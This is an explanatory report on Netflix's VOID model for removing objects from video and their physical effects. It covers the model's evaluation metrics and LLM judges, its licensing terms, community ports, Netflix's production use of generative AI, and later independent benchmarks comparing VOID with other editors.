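Motamed and colleagues also used Gemini as the only judge in their ablations and in the simulated test, saying it agreed most closely with the human participants. By rank order, GPT-5.2 agreed with the participants at least as well. Both people and GPT-5.2 ranked DiffuEraser above MiniMax-Remover, while Gemini ranked them the other way round. But people chose DiffuEraser only five times and MiniMax-Remover never, so the human study provides very little basis for preferring either judge.

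### Forty videos with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly what the correct edit looks like for the 75 real clips, so Motamed and colleagues put together 40 simulated clips with correct versions. Ten came from the set of shadow and reflection removals that Lee and colleagues had used for Generative Omnimatte. The other 30 were new Kubric and HUMOTO scenes with changed collisions and released objects, all kept out of VOID's training.

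| Program | Gemini, out of 30 | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower) | DreamSim (lower) | DINOv2 (higher) | FVD (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOID | 25.10 | 31.49 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 260.31 |
| MiniMax-Remover | 22.83 | 29.96 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 448.43 |
| Runway | 21.67 | 26.68 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 442.76 |
| ROSE | 21.62 | 29.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 480.18 |
| ProPainter | 21.38 | 30.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 471.13 |
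| DiffuEraser | 21.30 | 30.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 496.61 |
| Generative Omnimatte | 20.40 | 29.44 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 437.88 |

PSNR, the pixel-by-pixel measure, is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$ for pixels with values from 0 to 255, where MSE is the average squared difference. VOID's one-decibel lead over ProPainter means about a fifth less squared error. Small shifts in colour or position across the whole frame may partly explain Runway's low score, because they add error at every pixel even though a viewer would hardly notice them.

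The next three metrics use neural networks to compare frames. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts at each position in the two frames, so it is less sensitive than PSNR to small differences in texture. DreamSim is tuned to match people's judgments of whether two images look alike overall. The DINOv2 score measures the similarity between the features that DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, extracts from each frame.

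FVD (Fréchet video distance) takes movement into account. A video network turns each clip into a long list of features, and the metric compares the features of all the edited clips with those of all the correct ones:

$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary and which vary together. The score is 0 when the two sets have the same averages and the same variation. VOID scored 260.31, 41% below the next best result, Generative Omnimatte's 437.88.

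VOID's largest margins are in FVD and the judge's score, the two measures based on whole videos, and Motamed and colleagues take this as strong support for its physical plausibility. FVD is weaker evidence than they suggest because it compares one set of clips with another, not each edit with its own correct answer, so two edits could trade places without changing the score. It also relies on estimating how hundreds of features vary together, and forty clips are very few for that. The two measures disagree about Generative Omnimatte, which comes second on FVD and last on the judge's score.

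The judge's score is more informative here than on the real clips, because Gemini had the correct video to compare with each edit and didn't rely only on its own prediction of what should happen. VOID led MiniMax-Remover by 2.27 points.

VOID wins on every measure except LPIPS. Motamed and colleagues explain the exception with the example of a stick whose holder is removed. An edit in which the stick falls at the wrong speed may score worse than one in which the stick vanishes. This can happen with any measure that compares videos position by position, because a stick in the wrong place creates mismatches both where it is and where it should be, while a missing stick creates only the second.

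| Edit | Where the stick is | Cells that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Falls a little too slowly | Fourth cell | 2 |
| Hangs where it was held | First cell | 2 |
| Disappears | Nowhere | 1 |

The metric counts two errors when the stick falls too slowly, one where the stick is and one where it should be, but only one error when the stick is missing. It also scores the slow fall no better than a stick that hangs in the air, although an editor might well accept the slow fall and would certainly reject the hanging stick.

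Over a whole clip, speed may matter less than this suggests. In a 60-frame clip where the correct stick lands at frame 6 and the slow one lands in the same place at frame 12, the slow stick is wrong in about 11 frames, which makes 22 wrong cells. A missing stick produces nearly 60, so the slow fall scores much better. But a stick that falls at the right speed and comes to rest one cell away from the correct spot produces more than 100 wrong cells, which is worse than no stick at all. Position-by-position metrics therefore penalize a wrong resting place most, even though nobody could predict from the input exactly where a bouncing stick would end up.

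In one example from the paper's supplement, DiffuEraser and ProPainter left an obvious shadow behind but still beat VOID on LPIPS, DreamSim and DINOv2. VOID scored better only on PSNR. Motamed and colleagues use the example to show that these three metrics can miss such faults. VOID's narrow wins on DreamSim and DINOv2 in the main table, by 0.02 and 0.01, therefore shouldn't count for much. *VOR-Bench* later criticised the field's test sets and metrics more broadly, and proposed a trained evaluator that scores how completely the object is removed, how well the filled region matches the background and whether the result is logically plausible.

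A bigger problem is that 30 of the 40 test clips came from the same two generators as VOID's training pairs, and half of the remaining ten are also Kubric scenes. The test clips were kept out of training, so VOID couldn't have memorized the answers, but it had trained on the same kind of throw, the same physics engine and the same rule that objects being held start in mid-air. None of the competing models had trained on pairs like these.

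Comparing VOID with Generative Omnimatte, whose weights it started from, gives a rough idea of the advantage. Gemini scored VOID 4.70 points higher on the simulated clips but only 1.79 points higher on the real ones. Some of that difference may have other causes, since Gemini saw the correct answer in one test and not in the other, and the simulated set may contain more collisions and falls. The results are also averages over all 40 clips, so they don't show how VOID did on the ten shadow and reflection scenes alone.

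### Balloons, blenders and bowling pins

Motamed and colleagues support their claim that VOID generalizes with a gallery of real clips, including the balloon and the blender, whose effects they describe as unseen in training. Setting the examples beside the simulated pairs shows how new each one was:

| What VOID removes | What should happen | Closest case in the training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A bear holding a balloon | The balloon floats up | A held object is released, but falls |
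| People and their bowling ball | The pins stay upright | Nothing hits the target |
| A cat pushing a Jenga tower | The tower doesn't tilt | Nothing hits the target |
| Children pressing a blender's switch | The blender stays off | None |
| A dog chewing a stick | The stick falls | A held object falls |
| A rubber duck in a ball's path | The ball rolls on | Nothing blocks a moving object |
| The tower of Big Ben | Its bright reflection disappears | Objects vanish with their reflections |

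The bowling pin result is less impressive than it looks, because VOID was trained on similar cases. In its Kubric pairs, objects fly at a target, and deleting them leaves the target undisturbed. The clip is a somewhat harder test because it is real footage and pins are a new kind of target, but the physical lesson is the same. VOID also has little new to generate, since it can keep showing the pins as they stood before the ball arrived. The Jenga tower is harder because a hand and the cat push it at the same time, and VOID has to remove the effect of only one of them.

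No simulated pair contains anything like the blender. The information that pressing a switch starts a motor most likely came from Gemini, which was used to list the objects affected by the removal. The video model then had to keep a marked object as it was in the opening frames, much as it did with the pins.

The balloon is the best example of the seven. Every unsupported object in the HUMOTO pairs falls, so a network that had learned only from them would make the balloon fall too, but VOID made it rise. The most natural source of this behavior is CogVideoX, whose 35 million training clips almost certainly include many balloons. But Gemini may have marked the cells above the bear, which would have indicated the direction, and the text prompt may have mentioned floating. Running the clip with the whole frame open to change and only "a balloon" as the prompt would have shown whether the video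 model would make the balloon rise without those hints.

"Unseen in training" therefore means absent from the roughly 6,400 simulated pairs. The models VOID is built from may have been trained on footage of balloons. The results are useful to an editor whichever component is responsible, but the effects VOID can handle depend on what CogVideoX and Gemini have already learned, so it is likely to be weakest on effects that are rare in ordinary footage.

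VOID's new training data was entirely rendered, but its physics score on real footage was 1.36 points higher than the score of the model it started from. That score is an average over 75 real clips, so it is better evidence of generalization than a selected gallery. But Motamed and colleagues put the clips together themselves, so the score measures performance on the kind of removal they had in mind.

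### What each program was told

The prompts given to Aleph described what should happen after the removal. Motamed and colleagues cite this in VOID's favour, since Aleph lost despite the extra help.

VOID's prompts can also state the outcome, as in two of the three sample prompts that Motamed and colleagues published with the code. One of those two apparently belongs to the gallery's rubber duck clip. Motamed and colleagues don't say in the paper which prompts they used in their tests. If the prompts were like the published samples, VOID and Aleph received similar information, and VOID had an advantage over removers that take no text, such as ProPainter and MiniMax-Remover. If the prompts described only the background, VOID's win over Aleph is more impressive.

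Aleph was given a text prompt and scored only 2.61 on physics, so text alone evidently isn't enough. Gemini's map of the affected regions doesn't fully explain VOID's lead either, because VOID still scored 3.30 with the same judge on the same clips in the simple-mask ablation, which dropped that map. The most likely reason for VOID's lead over Aleph is therefore its training on simulated pairs, though the two programs also differ in size, base model and purpose.

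The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV 2026) has since accepted the paper as a poster, with the same title and the same six authors. The conference's list of accepted papers does not include results, so it does not show whether the reviewers asked about the prompts or whether any of the April figures changed.

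## What Netflix released, on what terms, and how it has been used

Motamed and colleagues dated the VOID paper April 3, 2026. The Recursive reported in *Netflix Collaborates with INSAIT to Launch Breakthrough AI Video Editing Tool* that the model was released the same day. By April 6, Business Today had reported that developers could get the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

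### Everything except the training pairs

Netflix published nearly the whole method. The Hugging Face page has the weights for Pass 1 and the optional Pass 2. Motamed and colleagues posted code on GitHub for running and training both passes, making and correcting quadmasks, and simulating training pairs. The repository also has sample clips and a notebook that downloads the weights and edits one of the clips. INSAIT links to an online demo on Motamed's own account, which requires no installation.

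The researchers withheld the training pairs because of "licensing constraints on the underlying datasets". Anyone can remake the Kubric pairs, since the script downloads its 3D objects automatically, and the example command produces 200 pairs. But about 4,500 of the 6,400 pairs came from HUMOTO, and developers need Adobe's permission to remake those. Adobe Research's *HUMOTO Dataset Subset and Preview* makes only a tenth of the recordings freely available. To get the rest, people have to email Adobe, whose staff handle requests manually and give research groups priority over individuals.

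Retraining also takes powerful hardware. Motamed and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory each. An outside team that suspects a fault in the data can read the scripts, but it can't see the clips Netflix trained on.

Netflix released more of its work on Vera, a later video-editing project involving three of VOID's researchers. *Dataset for Vera* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes 11,996 training samples of 49 frames and 6,005 of 81 frames.

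### What Apache 2.0 permits

Motamed and colleagues give VOID's licence on the download page as Apache 2.0, one of the most common open-source licences. It lets people run, change and redistribute the material for any purpose, including in a product they sell, without paying Netflix or publishing their changes. Anyone who redistributes the material must include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed.

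The licence also gives users permission to use contributors' patents where the contributions would otherwise infringe them. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses that permission. The licence gives users no warranty and no right to use Netflix's name or logo.

Netflix's licence allows commercial use of its own contribution to VOID, but Netflix can't grant rights that belong to others. A full working copy of VOID combines parts from Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Meta, Google and Netflix's own effects studio, Eyeline. The Decoder's conclusion, in *Netflix open-sources VOID, an AI framework that erases video objects*, that the licence "means it can be used commercially" is therefore true of Netflix's contribution but not necessarily of the full working copy.

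### The licence on the base model

The strictest conditions apply to the video generator. Alibaba PAI licenses its CogVideoX-Fun project under Apache 2.0, except for the 5-billion-parameter transformer, which stays under the CogVideoX License. The full text of that license is in *The CogVideoX License 2024*, an entry in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences.

Academic researchers may use the model freely. Businesses must register for a free basic commercial licence, and they need a further agreement if their service gets more than 1 million visits a month. The licence forbids military and illegal uses, and any act that may undermine China's national security and national unity. The licensor can revoke it, and disputes go to a court in Beijing. ScanCode LicenseDB classifies the licence as "Non-Commercial", which is a little too strict, because a small company can use the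 model commercially for free once it has registered.

It is less clear whether these terms apply to someone who only wants to run VOID. Anyone who follows Netflix's set-up instructions downloads the whole base model, including the restricted transformer. The program then replaces that transformer's weights with VOID's, but VOID's are a retrained version of the same weights. The CogVideoX License doesn't allow sublicensing, so unless Netflix has a separate agreement, it is unlikely to have passed on more rights than it received. Whether copyright protects model weights is disputed, however, and if it doesn't, there may be little to license. Netflix's model card lists the base model but not its license terms.

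Since registration is free, a cautious company can register. The cap on visits makes sense for a website that rents out VOID, as fal does, but it is harder to apply to a studio that repairs one shot in a film. The studio has no obvious number to count, and if the film's audience counts as visitors, Netflix itself would be far over the limit.

### Masks, credits and motion capture

The table lists the terms for VOID and for the other parts.

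| Part | What it does | Terms | Conditions for commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOID code and weights | Generates the edited video | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| CogVideoX-Fun transformer | Starting point for VOID's weights | CogVideoX License | Register; separate agreement above 1 million visits a month |
| Segment Anything 2 | Outlines the clicked object | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
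| Segment Anything 3 | Outlines affected objects, in the paper and the demo | Meta's own SAM License | Allowed, but not for military and some other uses |
| Gemini | Finds the affected regions | Google's terms for its online service | An account key and usage fees |
| *Go-with-the-Flow* code | Warps the noise for Pass 2 | Modified Apache 2.0 | Name the researchers in the credits |
| HUMOTO | Supplies motion for training pairs | Adobe's licence, on request | Separate commercial licence |

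Gemini runs only on Google's computers, so a user has to send the clip to Google to get a quadmask from the standard software. A studio may not want to do that with unreleased footage. Google can also change or retire the model, after which nobody could reproduce the paper's masks exactly. The community version that uses Gemma 4 avoids both problems, though its masks may be worse.

Pass 2 comes with an unusual condition. Burgert and colleagues added a tenth section to the Apache licence in the *Go-with-the-Flow* repository. It requires anyone who uses their work to make video for a film, or for "any production with credits", to name all 13 of the paper's authors in the credits.

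Motamed and colleagues thank that project for its code, including the tools for warping noise. If VOID's repository contains the code, the condition probably applies to any film shot finished with Pass 2, even though VOID is labelled as ordinary Apache 2.0. A licence on code doesn't protect the idea behind it, so a developer who wrote a noise-warping program from scratch would not be bound by the condition. An editor can also avoid the question by stopping after Pass 1.

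HUMOTO's licence doesn't directly affect people who only run the model. Adobe licenses the dataset separately for research and for business, and INSAIT is on its list of institutions with a research licence. Netflix isn't, but the list covers only universities and research institutes, and Netflix may well have a commercial licence. If VOID was trained under the research licence alone, that licence might restrict how the model can be used.

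The Decoder's conclusion is therefore right about Netflix's licence but too optimistic about VOID as a whole. Academics can use VOID with almost no restrictions. Companies can probably use it too, but they should register for the base model and check the credits condition before putting a Pass 2 shot in a film. They also have to accept Google's terms or make their masks another way.

### "First public AI model"

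AI Productivity's *Netflix Releases First Open-Source Model* calls VOID Netflix's "first-ever public AI model". *Netflix Open-Sources VOID Model for Video Object Deletion*, a short item that cites a Reddit post, also calls it Netflix's first public model release. The Recursive more narrowly calls it "Netflix Research's first publicly available AI tool". No such claim appears in Netflix's repository, on the model card, or in INSAIT's announcement.

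The claim is wrong about the company as a whole. Burgert and colleagues had already put code and trained weights for *Go-with-the-Flow* on GitHub by the time of a 2025 conference, and they list their employers as Netflix Eyeline Studios, Netflix and three universities. VOID's second pass depends on their method. Eyeline Labs, the studio's research division, has also released code for FlashDepth, which estimates how far away everything in a video is, and for CineScale, which generates video at higher resolution with Wan.

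Netflix had published a trained model long before that. In 2016, ten years before VOID, it made VMAF, its measure of video quality, open source. VMAF predicts how viewers would rate a compressed video. It combines several simpler measurements of the picture using a regression model trained on people's ratings, and the trained model files come with the code. VMAF is machine learning, though few people today would call it an AI model.

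The claim may be true in a narrower sense, since VOID appears to be the first generative model Netflix has released under its own name rather than Eyeline's. It may also be the first model on Netflix's Hugging Face account, which would explain why the claim spread among people who follow new models there.

### Forty gigabytes for a small picture

Motamed and colleagues say VOID requires a graphics processor with at least 40 GB of memory, such as an A100. Most gaming cards have less than half that.

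The weights account for only part of the 40 GB. At two bytes each, the five billion weights would take up 10 GB, but VOID stores them in one byte each by default, so they take up 5 GB. The program also needs memory for the text encoder, the video encoder and decoder, and the intermediate results for 85 frames. The default setting already keeps idle components in the computer's ordinary memory, and a slower setting moves the model onto the graphics card piece by piece.

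The model may therefore run on less than 40 GB of memory. Alibaba PAI lists a 12 GB gaming card among the hardware on which it ran CogVideoX-Fun, but does not say which version or clip length it used.

Early commenters on Reddit complained that a model with such demands produced such a small picture, and that the masks were too much work. Higher resolution is expensive because the network relates every patch of the video to every other. A patch covers two time slots and 2 by 2 cells of the compressed video, so a window of 85 frames at the default size contains

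$$\frac{22}{2} \times \frac{48}{2} \times \frac{84}{2} = 11{,}088$$

patches, or about 123 million pairs. Full HD has eight times as many pixels, which means eight times as many patches and about 64 times as many pairs, at each of the 50 denoising steps.

Users can change the frame size in VOID's settings. The base model supports frames of up to 1024 pixels, but the example command for VOID's Kubric scenes renders them at 384. A larger frame would therefore probably differ from VOID's training data, and the quality of the result is hard to predict.

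An editor can limit the loss by pasting only the changed region back into the full-size original, which keeps the floor and walls sharp. The falling guitar still has to be enlarged, because it is the only thing in the shot that the original doesn't show in the right position.

### The ComfyUI version

On April 14, *Void model* (Talmaj, 2026) proposed adding VOID to ComfyUI, and the project merged the code on May 6. This version covers both passes, and Talmaj supplied workflows for running them separately or together.

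An automated reviewer raised eight problems with an early draft of the code, some of which could change the result. The code resized the quadmask in a way that blurred its four values. The warped noise had no seed, the number that lets a program repeat a random draw, so two runs of Pass 2 with identical settings would have produced different videos. When a user asked for several versions at once, they all got the same noise and came out identical. GitHub marks some of these comments as outdated, which means the lines they refer to were later changed. Pass 2 videos made in ComfyUI may still differ from those made with Netflix's own program.

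The organisation behind ComfyUI also keeps its own copy of the model on Hugging Face. Its installation guide includes a file with CogVideoX's encoder and decoder. The guide originally listed the wrong folder for this file, which Lexius corrected in *Fix CogVideoX VAE folder in README*. People who install VOID this way don't have to visit Alibaba's page, so they may never see the CogVideoX License.

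### Trailers before films

In their paper, Motamed and colleagues expect that a model that can work out the effects of removing an object will help with visual effects in film and let non-experts do advanced editing. INSAIT describes VOID as an example of technology that could transform how people produce and edit video.

Some of the press went much further. Business Today suggested that a studio could avoid an expensive reshoot by erasing a truck from a filmed crash and having the car drive on. MobileSyrup was more sceptical, noting that the examples Netflix shared were set in rather empty places and that a crowded city might be harder. It also doubted that filmmakers would want such a tool, though producers might like the savings.

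In June, Netflix's own researchers wrote about VOID again, with a more modest use in mind. *Toward More Controllable AI Video Editing* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses trailers, teasers and short social media videos, all cut from existing footage. The researchers worked with the teams that make these and found that jobs such as removing an object without breaking the physics of the scene often take hours of specialised manual work. In one of their examples, Generative Omnimatte removes whatever was moving a pool float, but the float keeps moving.

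Promotional clips are a sensible place to start because small picture sizes matter less on a phone than in a cinema. The clips are also short, which suits a model that works on 85 frames at a time.

Yuan and colleagues also criticise editing methods that regenerate every pixel, because these can alter faces, performances or background details that should stay the same. VOID regenerates every pixel too. Vera, which they present in the same post, addresses the problem by generating new elements as a separate layer over the untouched footage. But Vera's published training data covers only adding objects and replacing backgrounds, so it can't simply replace VOID for removing objects.

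Netflix doesn't describe either model as ready for professional work. TVBEurope's *Netflix tech team publishes two research papers on AI editing* quotes the company as saying that "reaching production-ready quality will require addressing several limitations". No source shows VOID in use on a Netflix title.

### Generative AI in Netflix's productions

Netflix does use other generative AI widely. The company said generative AI had contributed to roughly 300 productions for 2026 (Vivek, 2026, *Netflix says it has used AI in over 300 titles*). The uses included crowds, battles and environments, and Netflix said the technology made such sequences faster and cheaper to produce. The total doesn't show how much of each production involved AI, and one background in one scene could be enough to count.

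Netflix has also bought outside technology, paying $587 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI company, according to Rowan Davies (2026) in *'We do not want this. Humans are artists'*. A first-person account of the company on Netflix's website describes a model that helps with missing shots, background replacements and incorrect lighting. InterPositive filmed its own dataset on a controlled soundstage to train the model.

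Mohsen Mousavi, an Eyeline vice president who co-wrote *Go-with-the-Flow*, told a conference in Turin that generative models can do 60 to 70% of the work, but that in film it is the last 30% that counts: stable frames, enough resolution and full creative control. This account comes from *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про that summarises Variety's report of the talk.

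VOID's output is low-resolution, moving objects in it can lose their shape, and an editor can direct the result only through the mask and a short text prompt.

Eyeline's artists use generative tools alongside other methods. For the stadium crowds in *Brasil '70*, a drama about the 1970 World Cup, they combined these tools with filmed people and conventional computer graphics. Mousavi said the crowds would have been very difficult to create on the budget with traditional methods.

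Mousavi said that current models handle water unpredictably, and that effects artists often need to break the physics of a liquid to get the look they want. Eyeline is working on controls that would let artists set a liquid's thickness, speed and foam at chosen moments. VOID is probably also weak at splashes and spills, since its training pairs contain no liquids.

His remark about breaking physics also applies to solid objects. A director may want the guitar to fall slowly or land out of shot, and VOID's training on accurate simulations makes those results harder to get. The editor could redraw the mask to change where the guitar lands, but VOID has no setting for how fast it falls.

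The growing use of AI has annoyed some viewers and artists. Davies described subscribers' worries about future films and shows after the InterPositive purchase, and called the purchase another reason to cancel a subscription. Five days later, Tom May's *Hate generative AI?* (2026), on the design site Creative Bloq, raised the idea of boycotting Netflix. Both objected to the company's use of AI in general, not to VOID.

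Netflix says publicly that artists stay in charge. The InterPositive account describes built-in restraints that keep "creative decisions in the hands of artists", and Yuan and colleagues write that the technology should always serve the creative intent. Neither statement was a direct reply to the July articles, and neither would satisfy a viewer who wants people to make the images rather than direct software that makes them.

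## Independent tests and newer methods, to November 2026

Motamed and colleagues ran all of the April tests themselves, and three-quarters of their clips with known answers came from the same simulators as VOID's training pairs. Other researchers have since run VOID on their own clips. *VideoPhysEdit* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct of these tests and describes its developers' rival method, a system from Fudan University that edits a clip by first rebuilding it as a physics simulation.

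VideoPhysEdit, which appeared in September, combines existing models and needs no additional training. The user supplies a clip, a written description of the edit and the frame where the edit takes effect. The edit can remove an object, insert one, or change an object's speed, mass, friction or bounciness.

### Rebuilding the scene as a simulation

The program works in seven stages:

1. A VLM names the kinds of object involved in the motion, a detector finds them in the first frame, and Segment Anything 2 outlines them in the rest.
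2. The program divides each object's motion into steady stretches, such as rolling or free flight, and short transitions around impacts.
3. It estimates the camera's position and the flat surfaces in the scene, and replaces each object with a textured sphere or box.
4. It works out where each object is in 3D, and how it is turned, in every frame.
5. It searches for starting speeds, masses, friction and bounciness that make the physics engine PyBullet reproduce the filmed motion.
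6. It applies the edit to this simulated scene and runs the physics again.
7. A video generator called Wan-Move produces the new clip, guided by the simulated paths and by a still frame that already shows the edit.

The fifth stage is the hardest, because a video doesn't show masses or friction directly. Collisions do give some of this information away. Suppose ball A rolls at 2 m/s into ball B, which is at rest, and that afterwards A moves at 0.5 m/s and B at 1 m/s in the same direction. Conservation of momentum gives

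$$m_A(2-0.5) = m_B \times 1, \qquad \text{so } m_B = 1.5\,m_A.$$

The balls separate at $1-0.5=0.5$ m/s after approaching each other at 2 m/s, so their bounciness (the coefficient of restitution) is 0.25. The video can't reveal the masses in kilograms, because doubling both would leave the motion unchanged. The program fills in such values from fixed assumptions.

These equations give only a first estimate. The program then simulates the scene with slightly different values and checks how well the simulated outlines match the filmed ones. It begins with the first steady stretch and adds one stretch or transition at a time. It keeps the best simulation and up to two alternatives, since two sets of values may fit the early frames equally well and produce different motion only after the next bounce.

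### The Physical Edit Score

To test the method, Yue and colleagues built PCVE-RigidBench, a set of 20 scenes simulated in PyBullet, with 129 edits in total, 30 of them removals. Each edit comes with the correct result, a four-second video of 96 frames.

A tracker follows every object through the edited video and the correct one. The trajectory error is the average distance in pixels between an object's two paths. A removed object has no error if it is gone. If it is still visible, its error is its distance from the nearest edge of the frame. The Physical Edit Score (PES) compares these errors with those of the untouched source video:

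$$\text{PES} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \text{TE}_i^{\text{edited}}}{\sum_i \text{TE}_i^{\text{source}}},\; -1\right)$$

Here $\text{TE}_i$ is the trajectory error of object $i$, and the sums cover the objects whose motion or presence the edit should change. A perfect edit scores 1, an edit only as good as the source video scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

In a made-up clip, a red ball hits a blue ball and bounces back. If an editor removes the blue ball, the red ball should roll on. In the source video, the red ball is on average 60 pixels from where it should be after the edit, and the blue ball is 100 pixels from the nearest edge.

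| Edited video | Error of red ball | Error of blue ball | PES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Blue ball is gone, red ball still bounces back | 60 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Blue ball is gone, red ball rolls on slightly too slowly | 20 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Everything is correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As the second row shows, a program can score well by erasing the object and leaving the rest of the motion unchanged. The score depends on the clip. If the red ball's error were 200 pixels, erasing the blue ball alone would score only 0.33.

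### Thirty removals

Yue and colleagues used the 30 removals to compare their method with VOID and several general video editors that work from written instructions. The strongest of these editors were MiniMax H3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5.

| Program | PES | Trajectory error, pixels | Mask overlap | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPhysEdit | 0.633 | 52.99 | 0.496 | 26.31 |
| VOID | 0.394 | 84.07 | 0.314 | 29.22 |
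| MiniMax H3 | 0.383 | 96.24 | 0.361 | 25.23 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.290 | 106.76 | 0.245 | 27.86 |
| Unchanged video | 0 | 140.52 | 0.317 | 29.86 |

Compared with the unchanged video, VOID cut the trajectory error by 40% and VideoPhysEdit cut it by 62%. VOID's lead of 0.011 over MiniMax H3 on PES is too small to mean much with 30 clips.

VOID had the best PSNR of all the programs, which fits its design, since the quadmask marks most of the frame to be preserved. But the unchanged video scored higher, because changing little gives a high PSNR when most of the picture should stay the same.

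Mask overlap is the area shared by an object's outlines in the edited and correct videos, divided by the total area the two outlines cover. VOID scored 0.314, no better than the unchanged video's 0.317. An object that should have been removed but is still visible counts as zero overlap, so erasing it should have raised VOID's average. The objects that were meant to stay therefore probably matched the correct video less closely than they did before the edit. They may have been in the wrong place, lost their shape or vanished.

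VideoPhysEdit's lead should be treated with some caution. Its makers chose scenes with rigid objects, which suit a method that represents everything as spheres and boxes. PyBullet generated the correct answers and also runs inside the method, and the researchers matched their equations to PyBullet's damping formula. VOID had a similar advantage in April. The comparison between VOID and the general editors is unaffected, because none of them had any connection to the benchmark.

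### Collisions that VOID left in place

Yue and colleagues also show four removals side by side, two from their benchmark and two from real footage. VOID erased the chosen object in all four but left at least part of the old motion.

| What VOID removed | What should happen | What VOID produced |
|---|---|---|
| A wooden block in a basketball's way | The basketball rolls on | Much of the old collision remains |
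| An apple that sets a soccer ball moving | The soccer ball isn't pushed away | Much of the old collision remains |
| A yellow ball on a tabletop (real) | The blue ball keeps moving right | The blue ball still turns back |
| A large ball beside a ruler (real) | The small ball stays at rest | The small ball still moves |

The ruler clip should have been easy, since VOID had trained on targets that stay undisturbed and got the bowling pins in Netflix's gallery right. The four examples show that VOID can fail on the kind of event it trained for, even in plain footage with two balls. But neither these examples, which a competitor selected, nor Netflix's gallery establishes how often VOID succeeds.

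The mask may explain the blue ball's path. Yue and colleagues made the quadmasks for the two real clips with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, not the larger Gemini 3 Pro. If the mask missed the blue ball, VOID would have kept the ball's old path. Yue and colleagues don't discuss the masks, so this is a guess. They also used only Pass 1, but Pass 2 probably wouldn't have corrected the path.

### PhyCoVE separates the object from its effects

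VOID's PES of 0.394 doesn't separate how well the model erased objects from how well it corrected the motion of other objects. *PhyCoVE*, which followed in November, measures the two separately. It is independent of Netflix but not of the earlier test, VideoPhysEdit, whose seven authors all worked on it with four colleagues.

The benchmark contains 533 edits of 110 source videos and covers elastic objects and liquids as well as rigid objects. VOID ran on the 178 edits that remove an object. For 21 of these, the team filmed the scene with a phone, once with the object and once without it. Slightly more than half of the removals involve something elastic or liquid, which VOID's training pairs don't include.

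The set-up was less favourable to VOID than April's. The team again used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pass 1 only, with 30 denoising steps instead of the usual 50. The accompanying text described only the background, so VOID had to predict the outcome from the video and the mask.

The main measure, counterfactual fidelity, asks how much of the required change a program made. For a single number $q$, such as the length of an object's path, it is

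$$\text{CF}(q) = \frac{q^{\text{edited}} - q^{\text{source}}}{q^{\text{correct}} - q^{\text{source}}}.$$

The score is 1 if $q$ changes as it should and 0 if it doesn't change. If $q$ changes too much, the score falls by the excess as a fraction of the correct change, so twice the correct change also scores 0. For each object, the benchmark averages the scores for several quantities, including its final position, its lowest point and the moment it comes to rest. If an object that should remain in the scene disappears, all its scores are −1.

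If an editor removes a person who is holding a mug still 1 m above the floor, the mug should land after about 11 frames at 24 frames per second. The mug's final position, the length of its path, its lowest point and the time at which it comes to rest all change.

| What the mug does | Scores on the four numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Falls correctly | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Lands in the right place after 22 frames | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
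| Hangs in the air | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Disappears | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

This ranking is fairer than one based on LPIPS, which can rank a video with a missing object above one where the object falls too slowly. Small errors in speed or position can't explain a low score here.

| Program | All removals | Removed object (simulated clips) | Other objects (simulated clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.354 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
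| Wan 3.0 | 0.354 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.336 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| VOID | 0.297 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Kling 4.0 | 0.289 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| JoyAI-Video-Edit | 0.266 | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| Kiwi-Edit | 0.216 | 0.89 | −0.08 |
| OmniWeaving | −0.087 | 0.65 | −0.59 |

VOID erased the chosen object almost perfectly, but its average score for the rest of the scene was 0.08, close to what the untouched video would get. No other program did meaningfully better. VOID's training on changed motion gave it no clear advantage over the best general editors, which are two years newer than the generator VOID is built on.

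VOID's average of 0.08 could come from very different scores, rather than from making 8% of the change in every clip. For example, two perfect clips and two in which the object vanishes would average 0. *PhyCoVE* doesn't break down VOID's scores by clip or material, so VOID may have done reasonably well on rigid collisions and badly on liquids. The four collisions above make that less likely, but four is a small sample.

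GPT-6 Astra, which judged the results with access to the correct video, gave VOID 2.90 out of 5 for following the edit. A score of 3 means that the right object changed in the right direction but with one substantial mismatch. MiniMax H3 scored highest for removals, at 3.15.

The judge also rated how plausible each video looked without the original for comparison. Across all types of edit, the seven general editors each averaged more than 4 out of 5 for plausibility but no more than 2.20 for following the edit. Some mistakes may look odd, such as a ball that turns back in the middle of an empty table. But if an editor removes whatever pushed a ball and leaves the ball rolling away, the result looks much like any other rolling ball.

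In nine of the 178 clips, the object is supposed to disappear only partway through. VOID removed it too early in eight of them. Its training pairs contain no examples of delayed removal, since the object is missing from the whole target video. Because there were so few of these clips, the errors had little effect on VOID's overall score.

The researchers had less of a stake in this comparison than in the September one, because VideoPhysEdit wasn't included in the 178 removals. Ten people also compared pairs of videos from the general editors, but not from VOID. Their ranking matched the fidelity scores, except that the top two were swapped.

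### Ordinary removals, shadows and footprints

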